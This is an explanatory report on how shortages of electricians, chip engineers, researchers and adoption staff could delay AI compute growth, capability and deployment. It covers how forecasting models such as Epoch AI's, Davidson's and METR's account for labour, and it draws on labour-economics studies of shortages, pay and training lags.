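# Skilled-worker shortages and forecasts of AI progress and deployment

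## Which workers does AI depend on, and where do they enter a forecast?

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several kinds of skilled work. Electricians, pipefitters and power-line crews build data centres and connect them to the grid. Engineers and technicians design and make the chips inside them. Researchers develop the models that run on those chips, and staff in firms and public bodies fit the models into everyday work. Most of these people need years of training, so forecasters have to decide whether a shortage of workers should delay a predicted date, and by how much. Many of these dates are for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the economy or society comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

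Some companies and investors believe that AI cannot scale faster than schools and employers can train the people who build and run it. Others expect high wages, substitutes for scarce labour and AI itself to relieve the shortage of skilled workers before it causes much delay.

In a letter to the White House science office, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote that the company's American building plans would require an estimated 20% of the existing workforce in skilled trades over five years. Elsewhere OpenAI calls labour shortages a growing constraint on American leadership in AI. Goldman Sachs Alternatives, an investment manager, estimates that the power sector and the grid will need about 760,000 additional workers by 2030. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away* that 207,000 of those jobs take three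 to four years of training. The asset manager BlackRock is more guarded. It thinks labour could become a constraint if training does not keep pace, and it notes that nearly a fifth of construction workers are over 55, according to Axios' *BlackRock's new AI warning*.

These forecasters have interests of their own. Lehane was asking for federal money for training, and Goldman was recommending investments in the companies that own the bottlenecks. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a smaller estimate: 63,000 to somewhat over 140,000 skilled workers needed beyond normal growth by 2030. The estimates differ partly because Goldman counts power and grid workers, while CSIS starts from the trades that AI data centres use.

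On the other side, *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that a data centre owner in a hurry could pay double for power generation and still come out ahead, because it makes up only about 7% of the total cost. The essay applies the same reasoning to most components, but suggests that labour might be the most acute shortage. More than 5,000 people work at the 1.2-gigawatt (GW) Stargate site in Abilene, Texas; at that ratio, 100 GW would take 417,000. That figure assumes all 100 GW is built at once. Crews move on when they finish a site, and the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of research from Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware. If the 100 GW were built over four years, it would need roughly half as many people at any one time.

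Abilene also shows that data centres can attract electricians in the short run by paying more. ITHome's *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工，有电气公司一天被挖走 42 人*, which relays a CNBC report of November 2026, quotes a local master electrician who has lost staff to the data centres. He says that they pay at least three times what he can offer, and that one firm lost 42 workers in a day. A homebuilder in the town told The Texas Tribune that his houses now take two months longer to build. Two men's accounts from one town prove little about the country, but they show how a real shortage of electricians can delay houses without delaying the data centre. Data centres can poach workers this way while they need only a small share of the trade. If OpenAI's 20% is anywhere near right, poaching will get harder and the industry will have to train people. Meta is already paying for a $115 million training programme with a builders'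 association.

### Capability and adoption are separate forecasts

A capability forecast predicts when an AI system will first be able to do something, such as carry out a research project without help. An adoption forecast predicts how many people and organisations will use AI in their work by a given date. Widespread adoption can come years after the capability. For example, a model might read medical scans as well as a specialist in 2027 while most hospitals still lack the staff to install it, check its output and change their procedures. That shortage would delay adoption without changing the date the model became capable.

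A shortage of electricians and other data-centre builders can affect forecasts of both AI progress and deployment, though not necessarily equally, because the same buildings are used to train new models and run existing ones. Much of the world's AI computing capacity lies outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing hardware tripled in 2025. When capacity is scarce, a well-funded laboratory can outbid other buyers or switch machines from serving customers to training. In that case, the shortage would affect ordinary users before it affected frontier capabilities.

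Adoption can also affect capability through revenue. If firms are slow to adopt AI, they pay less for it, and the companies that build data centres have less to spend on the next ones. It is uncertain how much this matters now. The free cash flow of the four largest spenders has fallen steeply, but Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, another leading AI developer, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

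### What each workforce limits

Tradespeople and power workers limit data-centre capacity, and therefore the supply of compute, the computation available for training, testing or running AI systems. CSIS estimates that each megawatt of AI data centre requires about 1,800 electrician-hours. A one-gigawatt site would take 1.8 million hours, or the work of about 900 full-time electricians for a year, at 2,000 hours each. This group also includes the technicians who keep finished sites running. TechRadar's *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* describes a survey in which 53% of operators had trouble filling vacancies, up from 46% a year earlier.

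Chip engineers and technicians limit the other half of compute, the output of processors. Chips and powered buildings are useful only together, so the scarcer of the two limits how fast compute can grow. Chip output can currently rise very fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the total computing power of the Google AI processors shipped by the chip company Broadcom doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, worries that AI companies could end up with more chips than their working sites can use. In that case, extra chip engineers would not make any AI system arrive sooner, just as extra electricians would not if chips were scarcer than sites.

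AI researchers work on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Forecasters combine this with hardware in a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if the first triples in a year and the second doubles, effective compute grows sixfold. Better algorithms can therefore make up for delays in building data centres. A new method that needs half the compute gives a developer the same gain as doubling its data centres, without the need for more electricians. Companies count on such gains. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, though this is a company's hope for the cost of running one model, not a measurement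 of research progress. Better algorithms can replace compute only up to a point, because researchers need compute for their experiments. Formal forecasting models have to include an assumption about how far this substitution can go.

Organisations that adopt AI need staff to connect models to their records, redesign work around the models, and take responsibility when the output is wrong. A shortage of these staff limits how much AI an organisation can use. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An organisation gains little from either increase if it lacks people who can put agents to work.

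Much of the evidence on the building trades is American. This narrow coverage matters less because, by Epoch AI's estimate, 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

### When a missing worker costs time

A worker shortage delays AI only if it holds up something that nothing else is holding up. An input is a binding constraint if adding more of it would speed up the whole process, while adding more of the other inputs would not. In a single project, the critical path is the sequence of steps in which any delay postpones the finish date.

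Take a site that will get its grid connection in 12 months. Finding electricians and completing the wiring will take 6 months, and this can go on while the site waits for the grid. The site opens when the slower of the two is done:

max(12, 6) = 12 months

Twice as many electricians might cut the wiring from 6 months to 3, but the site would still open in month 12 because power, the binding constraint, arrives only then. If electricians became so scarce that the wiring took 14 months, 8 months longer than planned, the site would open 2 months late. Both results assume that the wiring is done while the site waits for power. If most of the wiring could start only once power arrived, the site would need 12 + 6 = 18 months, and every month saved on the wiring would bring the opening a month closer.

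Real projects mix both patterns, and the stated cause of a delay can mislead. A 12-month wait for power may include a wait for people, such as line crews or the workers who assemble transformers. Forecasters therefore can't convert a vacancy rate or a headcount gap into months of delay at a fixed rate.

It also means that other obstacles can hide a labour shortage or make it irrelevant. Brian Martucci of Utility Dive, excerpted in The Week, lists worker shortages alongside grid limits, slow permits, local opposition and a lack of gas turbines. After New Mexico state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, the company warned that the project could be delayed or cancelled. More electricians would not have solved that problem. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that when Microsoft's quarterly spending came in below analysts' forecasts,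 its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers. The delays could come from missing workers, equipment or permits, and the spending figure doesn't show which.

Lead time, the time from deciding to build something or train someone until the result is usable, determines when the effects of a shortage appear. According to Lehane, the wait for critical electrical equipment is often more than two years. Meta will begin leasing two large sites, now in development in Texas and Louisiana, in 2028 and 2029. A shortage of electricians in late 2026 therefore threatens the compute available from 2027 onward far more than it threatens the models on sale today. Similarly, an apprentice who starts a four-year programme now will have little effect on a forecast for 2028.

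### The size of the build-out and the range of forecasts

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's tally of their guidance at the end of October. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the quarter and a possible $740 billion for the year. Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the quarter.

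About 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. Construction wages are only part of that 35%, so a company can raise them steeply without changing its total spending much. This explains the pay in Abilene, but higher pay doesn't shorten an apprenticeship.

The hardware has grown at a similar pace. The stock tripled in 2025, and additions have continued to rise. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Demand for electricians has probably risen more slowly than these figures suggest, because their work depends more on megawatts than on calculations per second, and newer chips do more with each watt. In Epoch AI's data on the largest single site, the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months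 (about 3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for power doubles every ten (about 2.3-fold). Even power is growing far faster than any apprenticeship system expands the workforce, so the build-out has to draw workers from elsewhere or use fewer of them per megawatt.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive range from the next few years to mid-century and beyond, partly because they define the milestone differently. A 12-month delay caused by a labour shortage would add a third to a three-year forecast but only 4% to a 25-year one. Twenty-five years is also long enough to train several classes of electricians, whereas over three years employers would have to rely largely on people who already know the trade or are learning it now.

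## How do forecasting models count human labour?

Some forecasting models include a number for labour that grows at a rate the modeller chooses. Others have no such number but use construction times, prices or growth rates that depended on how many workers were available. Some workforces don't appear at all. A model may already include the delay caused by a shortage, so a forecaster who adds one without checking may count it twice.

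### Workers inside construction times

Epoch AI has modelled how lead times could slow the growth of compute. The model assumes that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They will pay for a smaller step, perhaps tenfold, and wait to see what the resulting AI products earn before deciding on the next. A step that takes longer to build therefore delays that decision.

Large steps take longer because a developer runs out of things it can rent or buy ready-made. A developer can rent hundreds of AI chips from a cloud company within days. One that wants tens of thousands usually has to order its own, and one that wants hundreds of thousands often needs a new building. For the largest steps, existing chip plants can't make enough chips.

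| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip plant substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

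The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

It applies this rule to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. OpenAI's yearly spending on compute had risen from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, or 2.2-fold. If its stock of compute kept growing at that pace, the time needed to reach $1 trillion would be:

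ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

That puts a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Once Epoch AI includes the longer lead times, the date moves to around 2035.

By itself, the one-year rule would add less than two years of delay, because growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold steps. Epoch AI gets five years by letting the delays accumulate as compute grows. This fits its description of cautious investors, since a late result from one stage postpones every later stage. The rule is also uncertain. Near the end of the same essay, Epoch AI gives the increase as eight months per tenfold step and calls four months plausible. If the five-year delay shrank in proportion, it would be a little over three years at eight months and under two years at four.

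The model has no term for labour. In the last footnote, Epoch AI says it did not consider the time needed to train enough workers for major build-outs of AI chips. It gives this as an example of a bottleneck that could make the slowdown worse than predicted.

Workers still affect the model indirectly, because many of its lead times come from real projects. Between 2010 and 2020, for example, American chip plants took an average of around 2.5 years to build, including any time lost looking for staff. The model leaves out the possibility that future projects will have more trouble finding workers than past ones did.

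A company that takes five years to build a chip plant can train technicians during construction and have them ready for the opening. A data centre built in a year doesn't leave enough time for that, so its builder has to hire people who already know the trade. The AI company xAI did so at its Colossus site, which it finished in 122 days, although projects of that scale typically take two years. Epoch AI cites Colossus as evidence that companies can shorten lead times. But one company hiring for one site doesn't show that the whole industry could do the same at once.

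Growth since then has neither confirmed the predicted slowdown nor ruled it out. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year. This cannot be compared directly with the assumed 2.2-fold growth, which is in dollars, because a dollar buys more computation every year. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that computation per dollar doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, 2.2-fold growth in dollars would mean about 3.1-fold growth in computation, more than the 2.6-fold growth in the industry as a whole.

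OpenAI grew faster than the model assumed, since its fourfold growth in 2025 is equivalent to about 2.8-fold growth in dollars. But a year or two of such growth is a weak test, because most of the predicted delay comes when a single developer's compute costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Workers inside other people's plans

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI examines whether the compute used to train the largest models can keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It considers four possible limits: electric power, chip production, training data and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays as a model processes its data in sequence. Skilled labour is not one of them. Epoch AI concludes that by 2030 developers will probably be able to train a model with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It expects power to limit growth first, followed by chips.

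Epoch AI accounts for workers indirectly, through growth rates it takes from industry. It estimates that American data-centre capacity could grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, based on forecasts by electricity companies and independent analysts. For AI chips it projects growth of 30–100% a year, in line with chipmakers' plans to expand packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. The companies presumably considered staffing when they made these plans, but we can't tell from the percentages how much hiring they assumed or whether they expected it to be difficult.

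The study does mention workers when it discusses packaging. New packaging plants need specially trained staff as well as complex equipment, and Epoch AI says these constraints have limited output at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's AI chips. The study doesn't estimate how many staff are needed or how long they take to train.

Epoch AI cites US gas-fired power as a precedent for rapid growth, because the country added a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year. The workforce of that decade could build at this rate, but the precedent doesn't show that as many pipefitters and turbine crews are available today.

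### Researchers as an explicit input

Labour appears more explicitly in models of AI research. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimates the length of AI takeoff, which he defines as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His model uses three production functions, which are equations that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, computer hardware research and AI software research. Each has labour, capital and effective compute as inputs. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, labour varies exogenously, which means the modeller sets its path, so a shortage inside the model can't raise wages and draw in more workers.

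Davidson expects the research workforce to grow faster after "wake up", his term for the moment when investors and governments recognise how valuable AI will be. He places this at the point where AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, weighted by economic value. Annual growth in human labour then rises from about 4% to about 17% in hardware research, and from about 20% to 25% in software research.

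Davidson uses a growth rate of 17% a year for the labour going into hardware research, which doubles it about every four years. He based this rate on past growth in hardware research and other fields, including American defence and space research after the Second World War. He wonders whether faster growth would be more realistic, but is not sure the sector could use the extra money well. He also adjusts the inputs for quality, so beginners count for less than the same number of experienced engineers.

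Davidson's model of AI development has no separate term for construction workers. Davidson guesses that world spending on AI computation will double about every three years, based on chip-industry revenue, the time needed to build a chip plant, and the growth of munitions production in wartime. The model could represent a shortage of electricians only through a lower growth rate for that spending.

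Davidson does assume that people can change jobs immediately. This matters because of how his production functions combine the work of people and AI. He uses a low elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. His best guess is about 0.67, and any value below 1 means that a lot of one input can't fully make up for a lack of another. If AI automates a share x of all tasks and developers can run unlimited copies of it, output can rise at most by a factor of:

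1 ÷ (1 − x)³

When AI automates half of all tasks, output can rise at most eightfold. Workers who did the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which doubles the human labour in each and so doubles output. Abundant AI labour can then multiply that doubled output by up to four, beyond which the tasks still done by people limit it. If the displaced workers needed years to retrain, the doubling would be delayed, and until then output could rise at most fourfold.

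Davidson acknowledges that the assumption makes his dates too early. He expects the takeoff to last about 30% longer than in his model, because of this assumption, delays in putting AI to work in research, and work the model leaves out, such as gathering data. On the model's median of about three years, that adds roughly ten months. The 30% is a single judgement covering all of these, and he doesn't say how much of it comes from labour.

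The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also treats human labour as an explicit input, but it counts the staff of the leading AI developer rather than researchers across the economy. The model predicts when AI will be able to do all of that developer's coding, and later all of its research. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that growth in compute and human labour slows the further ahead the model projects. Its forecasters expect this slowdown and name "recruiting pipelines" as one possible reason, alongside limits on chip production, investment and energy.

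The AI Futures Project's new model, including a correction from January 2026, predicts a superhuman coder about five years later than the version behind *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress. The group attributes about one of those years to slower growth in the leading developer's compute and workforce combined, so the effect of slower hiring alone is presumably smaller. The supply of data-centre builders and chip engineers can affect the forecast only through the compute figure.

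The forecasters' earlier model had labour as the only input to software progress, so more workers would have produced more progress even without extra computers for their experiments. Adding compute for experiments to the model pushed the predicted date back by about another year. A model with labour as its only input can therefore exaggerate what additional researchers would achieve.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published a simpler model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the two after raising each to a power:

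research progress = labour^a × compute^b

If a were 0.5, a developer with 10% fewer researchers would make about 5% less progress, however much compute it had. The value of a is uncertain, and so is whether it stays the same when compute becomes abundant.

In the model, if AI does a share f of the research tasks almost instantly, research speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). When AI does 90% of the tasks, research goes ten times as fast, and the people doing the other 10% determine the pace. A shortage of those people would therefore still matter at a high level of automation. The research note took only about 15 hours to produce and warns that some of its assumptions could change.

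### Money in place of people

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy, has no explicit count of AI researchers. Hardware and software improve as companies spend more on research:

growth in efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × research spending^λ

Here θ sets the general productivity of research, and φ determines how much harder or easier progress becomes as technology improves. The exponent λ determines how much faster efficiency grows when spending rises. Doubling spending doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by 41% if λ is 0.5.

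Epoch AI uses spending so that it doesn't have to track human and AI labour separately. For anyone who thinks human researchers are a bottleneck, it suggests a lower λ, which makes money less effective in every year of the forecast. This is a rough way to model a labour shortage, because a real shortage might last only until more researchers finish their training.

*GATE* treats the construction of computing capacity in a similar way, through adjustment costs, which rise steeply when companies try to expand quickly. The total cost is proportional to:

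(1 + u)^χ − 1

In this expression, u is the pace of expansion relative to the existing stock, and χ determines how steeply costs rise with u. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With χ at 3, doubling u from 1 to 2 raises the cost nearly fourfold, from 7 units to 26.

The bottlenecks Epoch AI describes here are chip plants, specialised equipment and materials, but the formula also fits Abilene, where higher pay brought in electricians quickly. It fits a true shortage of trained people less well, because in *GATE* enough money can always speed things up. Epoch AI notes in its essay on lead times that *GATE* doesn't explicitly model steps that must happen in sequence. It also doubts the model's result that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI today.

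*GATE* lets users choose between two extremes for workers whom AI replaces. Either these workers move smoothly to tasks that AI can't yet do, or they leave the workforce for good. Neither option includes a period of retraining. Epoch AI says the choice typically has a modest effect on output growth.

These models account less clearly for the staff who introduce AI into firms. When Davidson says that AI could "readily" do a task, he means that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. This definition assumes they would have staff who could make those changes. His model also ignores the lag between developing AI and deploying it, which makes it a poor guide to adoption.

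### Past scarcity inside a trend

The simplest forecasts extend a line through past results without modelling any inputs, including human labour. One widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) report that it has grown exponentially since 2019.

A forecaster can extend this line without any figure for electricians or researchers, but the line already reflects past shortages. If a lack of electricians had made every data centre two months late throughout the period, the models trained there would also have arrived two months late, so every point on the line would be two months late too. A forecaster who extended the line and then added two months for the shortage would count it twice.

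A constant wait moves the line without changing its slope, whereas a wait that keeps getting longer makes growth slower. If companies go on starting projects at the old rate, then:

new growth rate = old growth rate × (1 − w)

where w is the number of years by which the wait lengthens each year. If projects take three months longer with each passing year, w is 0.25, and capacity grows at three-quarters of its former exponential rate. Fourfold growth a year would become about 2.8-fold.

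The effect on AI capability depends on how closely capability follows compute. Whitfill and colleagues derive from their model that a given percentage cut in the exponential growth rate of compute causes the same percentage cut in that of time horizons. In the example above, the time horizon would double every 5.3 months instead of every 4. They describe their experimental evidence for this relationship as limited. Their model also rules out AI improving its own software fast enough to keep accelerating without more compute. A developer can delay the effect of a slowdown on its largest models by devoting a larger share of its machines to training. Epoch AI estimates that leading laboratories could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years this way.

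A trend in AI progress also reflects past growth of the workforce. If human labour in software research has been growing by about 20% a year, as Davidson estimates, five more years at that rate would make it about 2.7 times as large. Extending the trend for five years assumes that laboratories can find that many people, or that something else will make up for the shortfall. AI that does research could do so, but the trend would then continue because of AI labour rather than growth in the human workforce.

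The early part of METR's trend is a poor guide to what happens when AI companies compete for a large share of a country's electricians. When the series began in 2019, developers could rent most of the compute they needed, and training a leading model didn't require a new gigawatt-scale site. If OpenAI's plans really would take a fifth of the American skilled trades, skilled workers will be scarcer in the coming years than in most of the years the trend covers.

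Forecasters can use only the most recent data, which reflect more of the current competition for workers, but they also reflect everything else that has changed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds that a plain exponential trend gives fully automated coding in 2034, while the faster recent trend, with a doubling time of about four months, gives 2030. That four-year difference compares with a shift of only about one year when the group adjusted its forecast for slower growth in compute and labour.

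## What is a labour shortage, and how fast can a skilled workforce grow?

An occupation has a labour shortage when, for a sustained period, employers want to hire more people than are willing to do the work at the current pay and conditions. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) uses roughly this definition, applied to a particular place and time. Some jobs are vacant even in a balanced market, because workers leave and employers take time to replace them. Barnow and colleagues concede that there is no precise line between a shortage and a market in which hiring is merely hard.

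Many claims of a shortage have little to do with unfilled jobs. In *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) distinguish five meanings of "shortage" just for people with doctorates. Even if all its laboratories were fully staffed, a country could have a shortage in two of these senses, either because it trains fewer of these people than it used to or because its competitors train a growing share of the total.

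Forecasters calculate a worker gap by subtracting the number of workers they expect an industry to have from the number they expect it to require. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, calls this gap a "projected supply shortfall". He observes that when forecasters extend old ratios of engineers to total employment, the projected requirements tend to exceed supply. The estimates from Goldman and CSIS also begin with projected needs. A need for 760,000 more workers by 2030 becomes a shortage only if higher pay doesn't attract enough people or lead other employers to manage with fewer.

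### Testing a shortage by relative pay

In the 1950s many Americans believed that the country was dangerously short of engineers. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*, proposed testing for a shortage by checking whether engineers' pay had risen relative to other workers' pay. If demand for engineers grows faster than supply at recent salaries, employers will bid up engineers' pay. The test uses relative pay because pay in most occupations rises over time anyway.

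On this test, engineers had become less scarce. Relative to the average earnings of all employees, their salaries from 1950 to 1954 were about a third lower than in 1929. Their pay had also fallen relative to that of doctors, dentists and lawyers. Engineers' pay jumped after the Korean War began, and their starting salaries rose by 39% between 1950 and 1955, compared with 32% for the earnings of factory workers. But starting salaries for graduates in all fields also rose by 39%. Blank and Stigler concluded that there had been no shortage of engineers up to at least 1955.

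Arrow and Capron, two economists who studied the same market, objected that employers had begun to complain only after the Korean War, so a comparison going back to 1929 did not address the shortage most people were concerned about. Folk, who quotes their reply and had another decade of data, finds that engineers' relative pay did rise from 1953 into the 1960s, and remarks that Blank and Stigler "simply published too soon". Aeronautical and electrical engineers were persistently scarce, while civil, chemical and mining engineers were fairly plentiful. Kuehn and Salzman take a different view from Folk, saying that economists in the early studies found little evidence of a classic shortage.

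The test is still useful for AI if it is applied to a narrow occupation and a recent period. An average for all construction workers could hide a severe shortage of electricians who can work on high-voltage equipment. The test also depends on employers competing freely for workers. Blank and Stigler argued that employers of engineers did, since the largest private employer had only about 2% of the country's engineers. A few very large employers might be able to keep pay from rising even when jobs go unfilled.

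Job advertisements are weaker evidence of a shortage. Blank and Stigler note that many people took the growth in newspaper advertisements for engineers as a sign of one. But they suggest that Air Force contractors might have found it easier to advertise more than to pay more, because the Air Force could review the salaries they paid. Barnow and colleagues regard a rise in the number and length of vacancies as the best sign of a shortage, but the United States has no such figures for most occupations.

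### Why jobs stay unfilled while pay rises

A shortage can last for years, even as pay rises, if demand keeps rising before pay has caught up. Arrow and Capron (1959) call this a dynamic shortage in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*. Suppose a firm wins a contract and wants 50 more engineers, but can find only 30 at its current salaries. It advertises for some months, then raises its offer, and more engineers apply. By then it has won another contract and wants 40 more, so it still has vacancies despite the higher pay.

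Folk gives several reasons why firms are slow to raise pay. They are often unsure what the market rate is, because salary surveys show only broad ranges. Many firms also have fixed maximum salaries. A firm that pays too little can still keep many of its experienced staff for a while, so the damage builds up slowly. A pay rise is also hard to take back, as Barnow and colleagues point out, whereas a firm can stop overtime at any time.

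Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, works out the mathematics. He assumes that pay rises in proportion to the number of unfilled jobs. If demand grows steadily, the shortage grows too, but only up to a limit. For a single occupation, the limit is:

long-run shortage = e ÷ (k × s)

Here e is the number of extra workers employers want each year if pay stays the same. The term s is the number by which a 1% pay rise reduces unfilled jobs, because more people apply and employers want fewer workers. The speed of reaction, k, is the percentage by which pay rises in a year for each unfilled job.

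Suppose demand grows by 40,000 workers a year and each 1% rise in pay closes the gap by 4,000. If employers raise pay by 1% a year for every 2,000 unfilled jobs (so k is 0.0005), the shortage settles at 20,000, where pay rises by 10% a year and closes the gap as fast as growing demand widens it. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would settle at 10,000, but pay would still end up rising by 10% a year. Once demand stopped growing, the shortage would gradually disappear.

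A dynamic shortage can persist through a long boom without getting steadily worse. If 20,000 jobs are unfilled two years running, that doesn't mean 40,000 will be unfilled two years later.

In Arrow's full model, workers and employers can switch between many occupations, so growing demand in one usually raises pay even in others where demand has not grown, as homebuilders in Abilene have found. Employers who can't match the higher pay go without the workers they need. In the 1950s, American school systems had fixed salary scales that did not allow extra pay for mathematics teachers, and according to Folk, unqualified people ended up teaching a substantial part of high-school mathematics.

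Sometimes a shortage eases mainly because employers want fewer workers. Barnow and colleagues describe how grocery chains created a shortage of pharmacists by opening pharmacy counters, then lost interest as wages rose and positions became harder to fill. Data-centre owners are less likely to give up, because wages are a small part of their costs, so the employers who drop out will mostly be others competing for the same workers.

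### How training delays cause booms and gluts

In Arrow's model, the supply of workers responds to pay at once. But engineers and electricians take years to train, so for a while higher pay can only move existing workers between jobs. *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2016) describes the usual view among economists that the supply of scientists and engineers barely responds in the short run but responds strongly over longer periods.

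The delay can turn a shortage into a glut. Freeman's *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976) applies this idea to the United States from 1948 to 1972. In a cobweb model, students choose a career based on current salaries. When engineers' pay is high, more students enrol in engineering, and four years later they graduate and look for work at the same time. Pay then falls, fewer students enrol, and four years later employers are short of engineers again.

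Suppose starting pay is 10% above its normal level. Each 1% of extra pay attracts 800 more students, and each 1,000 extra graduates lower starting pay by 1%. Four years later there are 8,000 extra graduates and pay is 8% below normal. As a result, 6,400 fewer students than normal enrol, and after another four years pay is 6.4% above normal. The swings shrink by a fifth each time. If each 1% of pay attracted more than 1,000 students, the swings would grow.

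In a 1988 thesis, Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis and extended it to 1986. His version closely tracked the rises and falls in engineering enrolment, and he found that research spending and engineers' relative starting pay were both important.

Real students are probably less short-sighted than those in the cobweb model. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, find that enrolment is "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, and that a model in which students try to anticipate future demand fits the American data reasonably well. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) describes an earlier version of their model. In it, freshmen are less likely to choose engineering when engineering schools are already full, because they expect to graduate into a crowded market, and this makes the swings milder. *Enrollment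 Responses to Labour Market Conditions* applies the same framework to Canada and also finds support for it.

If students do look ahead, a high wage today may not fill training programmes. A school leaver who thinks the data-centre boom will be over by 2030 has good reason to choose another trade, whatever electricians earn in 2026. Ryoo and Rosen think government subsidies to train people ahead of demand are misplaced unless officials know more about the future than people in the market.

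These studies are about engineers with degrees, and their results may not apply to the building trades. An apprentice needs an employer to take them on and a journeyman (a tradesperson who has finished an apprenticeship and may work unsupervised) to work beside. Even if thousands of school leavers want to become electricians, the number of apprenticeship places can limit how many of them can train.

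### Counting the workforce year by year

Ryoo and Rosen's model contains a piece of bookkeeping that works for any trade. With the training time written out, it becomes:

next year's workforce = this year's workforce − retirements and other exits + people who began training L years ago + other entrants

L is the length of the training. The third term should count only people who finish the training and enter the trade, and they can be far fewer than those who start. Folk reports that about 325,000 Americans earned a first degree in engineering during the 1950s, but in 1960 the country had only 220,000 working engineers under 35 with degrees.

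Other entrants include immigrants, people returning to the trade, and people who learned it some other way. Their numbers are easy to underestimate. In 1949 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that the country would have 450,000 engineers in 1960, but Blank and Stigler's comparable count for 1950 is already about 475,000. Blank and Stigler trace much of the error to people who had become engineers without an engineering degree. There were probably several times as many of them as the Bureau had assumed.

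In an illustrative example, a country has 800,000 qualified electricians, and 20,000 leave the trade each year. Apprenticeships last four years, 28,000 people start one each year, everyone finishes, and nobody enters the trade any other way. The workforce therefore grows by 8,000 a year, or 1%. At the start of year one, the country doubles its annual intake to 56,000.

| Year | Journeymen at the old intake | Journeymen at the doubled intake | Extra apprentices | Extra labour, in journeyman equivalents |
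|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 808,000 | 808,000 | 56,000 | 28,000 |
| 3 | 816,000 | 816,000 | 84,000 | 42,000 |
| 4 | 824,000 | 824,000 | 112,000 | 56,000 |
| 5 | 832,000 | 860,000 | 112,000 | 84,000 |
| 6 | 840,000 | 896,000 | 112,000 | 112,000 |

The extra journeymen appear only after year four, when the first large class qualifies. But apprentices work while they learn. If each does half as much as a journeyman, the larger intake supplies the equivalent of 14,000 journeymen in year one and 28,000 in year two.

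But apprentices need supervision. If each one takes up a tenth of a journeyman's time, the gain in year one falls from 14,000 to 11,200. In practice, beginners need more help and get less done than fourth-year apprentices, so the gain would be smaller than this estimate in the early years and larger in the later ones.

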